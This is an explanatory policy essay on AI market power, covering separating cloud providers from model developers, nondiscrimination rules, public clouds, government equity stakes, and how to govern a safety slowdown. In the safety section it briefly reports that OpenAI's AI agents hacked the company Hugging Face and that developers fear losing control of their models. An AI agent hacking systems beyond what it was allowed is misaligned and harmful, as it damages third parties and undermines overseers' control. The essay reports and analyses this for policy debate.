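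Even if a split would make shareholders richer, it could still reduce construction, because a company can be worth more to investors while building less. If owners would gain, it is also unclear why the companies have not split voluntarily. Their managers may prefer to run larger companies, but integration may also bring savings that outsiders underestimate.

Supporters say competition also drives investment. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that competition pushes established companies to improve and encourages startups to try disruptive ideas. Ramzanali cites an essay that credits antitrust actions against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft with helping innovation in computing. Of the three, only AT&T was broken up. The government dropped its case against IBM in 1982, and an appeals court overturned the order to split Microsoft in 2001. If those two cases helped,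 it was because the companies behaved more carefully while the government was suing them, which supports enforcement more than separation.

The proposal's largest gap is an exemption for companies that use their own computing infrastructure. Ramzanali includes it because organizations of all sizes run their own servers and a regulator could not sensibly police them all, but acknowledges that it would leave some vertical integration in place, such as Meta's AI data centers. Harbor could also use the exemption to stop renting servers to outsiders and keep them all for Pilot, leaving Lark without a supplier. Harbor is unlikely to give up $4 billion a year, but it could make the change gradually by reserving each new data center for itself.

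### Nondiscrimination and interoperability

A nondiscrimination rule would regulate how Harbor treats its customers without breaking it up. Rahman and Khan's 2016 version drew on railroad law. In the nineteenth century, railroads secretly gave lower rates to favored shippers such as Standard Oil, as Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recounts. In response, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable, public rates and banned discrimination. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* takes the same approach to AI.

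Ramzanali's version would forbid cloud companies to discriminate in access, price or quality among "similarly situated customers". It would also ban them from reserving scarce capacity for preferred customers, using confidential data to copy customers' products, charging for moving data out, and bundling cloud services with unrelated products. They could not offer discounts in return for spending commitments or give away cloud credits. They would have to publish their policies on prices and on who gets served first.

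The capacity rule would matter more to Harbor than the price rule. If Harbor had to charge Pilot the same $4 billion as Lark, Pilot's profit would fall by $1 billion and the cloud division's would rise by $1 billion. Harbor as a whole would lose nothing and could keep Pilot's prices the same. But if Harbor received 100,000 new chips that both models needed, giving Lark half would leave fewer for Pilot. A regulator could check the split from delivery records, although Harbor would surely argue that its own division isn't a "customer".

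A regulator would have to set the rent to lower it, and Narechania and Sitaraman include rate regulation among their tools. Electricity regulators typically let a utility recover its costs plus a fair return on its investment, which gives it a reason to invest too much. That incentive would be awkward in AI, where many people already fear overbuilding. The regulator would also have to estimate how quickly a chip loses its value. If it got this wrong, either Lark would pay too much or Harbor would be discouraged from buying more chips.

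The ban on discounts would take free credits away from startups and end the reward large customers get for promising to buy years in advance. Cloud companies borrow against such promises to build data centers. Ramzanali sees the discounts as a way to lock customers in and hide what others pay, but a contract can do both and still help finance a data center.

Interoperability rules would make it easier for Lark to leave Harbor. Ramzanali would require cloud companies to let customers take their data with them for free and to support common open standards. An agency would decide which products must work together. One example in the proposal is a life science company that keeps its data on Amazon's cloud, trains models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and later runs them on Google's. If moving costs Lark $600 million, Harbor can overcharge it by nearly that much over the length of a contract before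 Lark has a reason to leave. If the rules cut the cost of moving to $200 million, the possible overcharge falls to just under that amount. The rules can't remove the delay in moving huge amounts of data, and they wouldn't help if every other cloud were full.

Some cloud companies have already dropped their transfer fees. Ramzanali, citing von Thun and Lavin, says this may have little effect while other barriers remain, such as Microsoft's higher charges for using Office outside its own cloud. That is a good reason to regulate the whole set of practices instead of one fee. But a regulator would have a lot to watch, since a company that loses one way of keeping customers can look for another.

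These rules would almost certainly need a new statute. Courts have become less willing to order companies to deal with their competitors. In 2025, an appeals court threw out the federal net neutrality rules, ruling that the Federal Communications Commission lacked the authority to require broadband companies to treat internet traffic equally. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that nobody has successfully applied public utility law to a new industry in decades.

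Regulated companies may also come to like their regulators. According to Phenomenal World (2026), the electricity magnate Samuel Insull supported state regulation in 1910 to prevent cities from taking over the business. Trucking is a worse example for the neo-Brandeisians. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which Ramzanali cites as a precedent for separating railroads from truck companies, also gave the railroads' regulator control over who could start a trucking business. The agency kept new truckers out for decades, until Congress loosened the rules in 1980. A cloud regulator could similarly protect Amazon from newer companies, particularly since Ramzanali's rules would apply to new entrants from their first day.

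Narechania and Sitaraman reply that waiting has political risks too, because it gives AI companies time to entrench their influence. For the Roosevelt Institute, Wilkins proposes opening regulation to the people it affects. She points to the FTC under Khan, which held public meetings and invited the public to comment on mergers. Those changes let workers and small businesses speak, but Amazon can still afford to send a lawyer to every meeting. A simple ban on owning both a cloud and a model would give lobbyists fewer decisions to influence than detailed rules of conduct would, which may be the best argument for separation.

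### A public option for computing

The government could run its own cloud to compete with Harbor instead of regulating it. Narechania and Sitaraman include public options among their tools, and *After the AI Crash* proposes building a public cloud from data centers stranded by a downturn. Congress would have to provide the money. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator has suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial production for national security.

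The cost of a public cloud depends on who would use it. Anthropic's promise to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon comes to about $11 billion a year over a decade, more than the entire budget of the National Science Foundation, which was about $9 billion in 2024. A public cloud big enough for Lark would be one of the government's largest technology programs. One for universities and small startups would be far cheaper, and those customers have the least bargaining power now.

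If the government bought after a crash, it would pay less for the buildings but not for electricity, and chips lose much of their value within a few years. It might also have to bid against Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the same sites. Renting servers from those companies for researchers would avoid construction and make computing cheaper for the researchers, but it would also give the companies even more business.

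Even a small public cloud could help Lark indirectly. Harbor knows that its servers cost $3 billion to run, but Lark and any regulator can only estimate that cost. If the government ran similar servers, a regulator could compare their costs with Lark's $4 billion bill and tell how much of the bill was profit. Franklin Roosevelt made this argument for public electricity in 1932, when he called government power plants a "yardstick" for judging what private companies charged. Harbor would still own Pilot and a fifth of Lark, and without rate regulation it could keep charging the same price.

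## Should the public own part of AI companies, and who should oversee their safety?

The government could own part of a company like Harbor instead of regulating it or competing with it. Public equity means shares in a private company held by the government or a public fund. Unlike the separation of clouds from models, this remedy has advocates on the Roosevelt Institute's staff: Wilkins and Todd Tucker, who directs its work on industrial policy and trade.

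Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, an article for *The Nation*, defend public ownership but complain that the public had little or no chance to debate the Trump administration's deals to take shares in companies. In 2025 the Commerce Department took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for some $8.9 billion that the Biden administration had already awarded it as grants. By July 2026 the stake was worth about five times that amount, and the Trump administration had announced shareholding deals with more than two dozen companies, in industries from rare earths to energy. Wilkins and Tucker note that public bodies own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, and credit such ownership with limiting the loss of jobs to other countries.

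Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a sovereign wealth fund for AI, a state-owned fund that would hold shares on the public's behalf. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also raised the idea of public stakes, according to the Roosevelt Institute's newsletter *How to Keep Big Tech from Deciding Our AI Futures* (2026). The newsletter suggests spending the money on workers displaced by AI and on climate change. Wilkins and Tucker care at least as much about control. They write that voters "do not get to elect OpenAI's board" and have no say in whether a chatbot favors engagement over accuracy or whether a new data center runs on gas or wind.

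### What would a public shareholder get?

A fund that owned part of only one AI developer would provide a modest amount of money. At Anthropic's offering price, 10 percent of the company was worth roughly $106 billion, or about $310 for each American. Norway's government aims to spend about 3 percent of its oil fund each year. At that rate, the stake would pay for about $9 of public spending per person per year. A fund that also owned a tenth of Google and Microsoft would have several times as much to spend. Intel is a favorable example, since a government with two dozen investments will probably lose money on some of them.

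Shares would not automatically give voters the say that Wilkins and Tucker want. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, owners of ordinary voting stock can help elect directors, vote on mergers, inspect some company records and sue directors who breach their duties. They also receive a share of any dividends. But the directors and the managers they appoint run the business, which includes deciding how to power a data center or train a chatbot.

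Any further control depends on the terms of the stake. The Intel agreement gave the government a valuable investment but very little control. The government has no board seat and, with limited exceptions, must vote as Intel's board recommends. It got more control over US Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The government received a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the president block some plant closures and a move of the headquarters. Three months later, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration objected.

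A public fund would need special terms at Anthropic too. A fund with a 10 percent stake could not outvote the founders, who control a majority of the votes on most matters. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the fund could sue directors who neglected the duties that come with that status. But so could a private investor with a few million dollars of stock, and the law gives directors wide discretion.

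Someone also has to cast the public's votes. In the Trump administration's deals, the executive branch does, so a voter can influence Intel only through a presidential election about many other things. An independent fund would make it harder for a president to reward friendly companies and punish others, but it would also be less accountable to voters. Norway limits its oil fund to 10 percent of any listed company's voting shares because it wants the fund to invest in companies rather than run them. A similar fund could raise money for the public without doing much to democratize AI.

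Lawmakers can also take control without buying shares. In April 2025, the British Parliament let ministers direct British Steel while a Chinese company still owned it. If Congress wanted data centers to run on wind power, it could pass a law requiring that of every company, including those in which the government owned no shares.

### Expropriation and conflicts of interest

A June 2026 post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by the magazine *Reason*, called Sanders's plan a dangerous and unconstitutional expropriation of AI firms. Wilkins and Tucker present the post as typical of the free-market right. But they also mention a critic on the left, the economist Robert Reich, who has likened Trump's stakes to Nazism. They think such language distracts from the question of who gets to decide how AI develops.

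The strength of the constitutional objection depends on how the fund would get its shares. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. The government can buy stock at the market price, or ask for stock in return for a grant, as it did with Intel. But if Congress made a company issue enough free shares to give the public 10 percent, the existing owners would lose a tenth of their holdings, and a court might well call that a taking. Congress has broad power to tax, so it could describe the transfer as a tax payable in stock, but judges would then have to decide whether a charge on a handful of companies was really a tax. Voluntary deals avoid most of this problem, although a company that depends on federal contracts may find it hard to refuse one.

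The Open Markets Institute also opposes the idea, though it agrees with the Roosevelt Institute on much else. The November 17 issue of its *Corner Newsletter* (2026) called government stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable". Anti-monopolists have reason to hesitate because they want the government to restrain dominant companies, and a government that owns shares in those companies profits when they dominate.

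Suppose the government owns 10 percent of Harbor, and Harbor raises Lark's bill by $500 million. If both companies pay the 21 percent corporate tax, the government collects $105 million more from Harbor and $105 million less from Lark, so the tax gives it no financial reason to favor Harbor. Owning shares in Harbor creates a conflict of interest because, leaving aside Harbor's own stake in Lark, the government's tenth of Harbor's extra after-tax profit is $39.5 million, and it has no offsetting loss unless it also owns part of Lark.

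A fund with equal stakes in every AI company would have no reason to favor one over another, but it would gain if they all charged their customers more. Economists have studied this problem, known as common ownership, among private investors. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that overlapping shareholders had raised American airfares by 3 to 7 percent, though other economists dispute the finding.

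Volkswagen, one of Wilkins and Tucker's examples, suggests that public owners can be too close to a company and still be willing to punish it. The German state of Lower Saxony has about 20 percent of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board. In 2015, American regulators, who had no stake in the company, announced that it had cheated on diesel emissions tests. Lower Saxony's premier later acknowledged that his office had shown Volkswagen a speech about the scandal before he gave it. He said this was to check facts and legal points. But in 2018, prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined the company €1 billion, which went to the state.

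The fine was a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because a government that owns a tenth of a company bears only a tenth of any fine and may collect all of it. It collects nothing from a breakup or a price cap, so the conflict of interest is likely to be worst for the remedies neo-Brandeisians most want. Separation would be an exception if Ramzanali is right that it need not hurt shareholders, because the public fund would own shares in two companies instead of one.

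Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that senior Trump officials had discussed buying stakes in major AI companies, and that Altman had suggested OpenAI might give the government shares voluntarily. Companies seldom give away stock without expecting something in return, and OpenAI would benefit greatly from a friendlier government. Altman may also prefer negotiating a stake to having Congress impose one.

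According to the Roosevelt Institute's newsletter, other countries combine public-interest powers like these with guardrails on corruption. For antitrust, the most useful guardrail would be to separate the officials who vote the public's shares from those who bring cases, and to publish every vote and every meeting with the company. These steps would help, but a president who appoints the heads of both agencies could still pressure either one.

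Three researchers in the Roosevelt Institute's residency with Data & Society are studying how policy could steer private capital toward a less concentrated economy and how to stop investors from neglecting other critical sectors, according to the institute's *What Will We Do About the AI economy?* (2026).

### Why Wilkins distrusts a voluntary slowdown

In September 2026 the argument about who should control AI companies turned to safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI's developers privately think it might wipe out humanity within ten years. Some colleagues publicly agreed but kept their jobs. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed voluntary measures to slow AI development, citing in part an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed the idea. Nolan (2026) had already reported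 in July that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta were asking for the US government's help with a slowdown plan.

Wilkins (2026) responded on September 14 in *Fear Itself*, a post on the institute's blog. She accepts that the risks are real and treats the insiders' warnings and the hacking incident as signs of how much is at stake, but she objects to letting the companies regulate themselves.

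She worries that talk of extinction may draw attention away from more immediate and predictable harms when people have limited capacity for reform. This is a fair point about politics, but it does not reduce the larger risk, and a catastrophe would harm the same workers and communities. Some of the work also overlaps, since a regulator with the power to inspect models could look for both discrimination and dangerous behavior.

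Wilkins also warns that companies can use safety as a "moat", because frightening risks make it easier to justify barriers against competitors. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year in testing and paperwork, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its annual revenue on compliance, based on its latest quarter, while a startup with $40 million in revenue would spend half of it.

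The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, makes a similar accusation from the right. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that Amodei is pursuing "regulatory capture" by using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would shut out startups and open-source models. Sacks concludes that the government should not impose such rules, while Wilkins concludes that the public should write them instead of the companies.

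Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption based on size does less for open-weight models. If the law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no developer that had published its model's weights could comply, whatever its size. Such a rule could protect both the public and Anthropic, so a safety rule may be necessary even if a company would profit from it.

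### What would public oversight involve?

Wilkins wants democratic oversight of AI development, with workers and civil society taking part in the decisions. Steele (2026) argues in a separate post for the institute, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. In American finance, an industry-funded organization already writes and enforces many of the rules for stockbrokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

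The 2008 financial crisis gives Steele's argument some support. From 2004, the SEC let the largest investment banks choose whether to accept its supervision of their whole business. By the time the SEC ended the program in September 2008, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had needed buyers to rescue them. The SEC's chairman concluded that voluntary regulation did not work. But Citigroup, which had been under compulsory federal supervision, also needed a bailout. A public AI regulator would need skilled staff and the power to stop a company, as well as a legal mandate.

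The companies and the White House chose a voluntary approach. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump on September 29. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Howell (2026), writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, argues instead that AI leaders should find solutions themselves rather than leave the problem to politicians. The companies do know their models best and can stop a training run faster than Congress can pass a bill, but they can also restart it whenever they like.

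Workers could supply some of the knowledge a regulator lacks. Roosevelt Forward presents Wilkins's proposal for sectoral bargaining partly as a way to pool what workers at different companies know about AI. The Roosevelt Institute followed the proposal in November 2026 with Patrick Oakford's brief on two labor reforms for an AI economy.

### Would more competition make AI less safe?

People who worry about catastrophe have a serious objection to the whole anti-monopoly program. If developers cut corners because they fear losing to each other, adding more developers could make this worse. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* describes companies racing to automate AI research even though they recognize they could lose control of their models. Anthropic said the world should have the option to pause, but that it would not pause alone because the "least cautious" developers might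 catch up.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will be reckless. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of skipping a crucial test, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that at least one skips it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With ten, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of competing AI teams, each of which can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. It also finds that adding teams can increase the danger.

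Anti-monopolists can reply that the current race is happening in a concentrated industry. Suppliers' money has helped the few leading developers go faster, and Anthropic's computing commitments make a long pause expensive. Separating cloud companies from AI developers might slow the race by cutting off some of that money. Critics say separation would reduce investment in data centers, which people who want AI to slow down would consider a benefit.

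But this reply is awkward for advocates who also promise that competition will speed up innovation. If competition brings better models sooner, it probably brings dangerous ones sooner too. The risk depends on the remedy. Nondiscrimination rules, or a public cloud for universities and small startups, would mostly help people who build applications or study existing models, while a public cloud big enough for Lark could add another company to the race to build better models.

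Binding safety rules are the better reply. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but they can't save money by skipping inspections, because federal regulators require them of every airline. If every AI developer had to pass the same tests before releasing a model, a company would lose less by being careful. But three developers would be easier to inspect than thirty, and American law does not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are only months behind. Neither competition policy nor an American monopoly can solve that last problem.

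### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

An agreement among competitors to delay their products looks a lot like the unreasonable restraints of trade that the Sherman Act bans, and good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Shared standards for testing models would be easier to defend than a joint promise to stop training for six months.

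AI companies have therefore asked for an exemption from antitrust law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a *Washington Monthly* article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership. They have reason to fear that executives who meet to discuss a pause could also discuss prices or agree on rules that hurt smaller developers.

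The companies' legal worry is reasonable too. The Justice Department can tell them in advance that it does not plan to sue, but a state or a customer still could, and a customer who wins can collect three times its losses. The Defense Production Act offers legal protection without a new exemption. It lets the president sponsor voluntary, government-supervised agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The administration would have to show that a slowdown fits the law's purpose.

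A slowdown required by Congress would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a federal law are not conspiring with each other. It would also meet Wilkins's objection to self-regulation. But Lau and colleagues report that in September, the month the companies made their voluntary promises, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.
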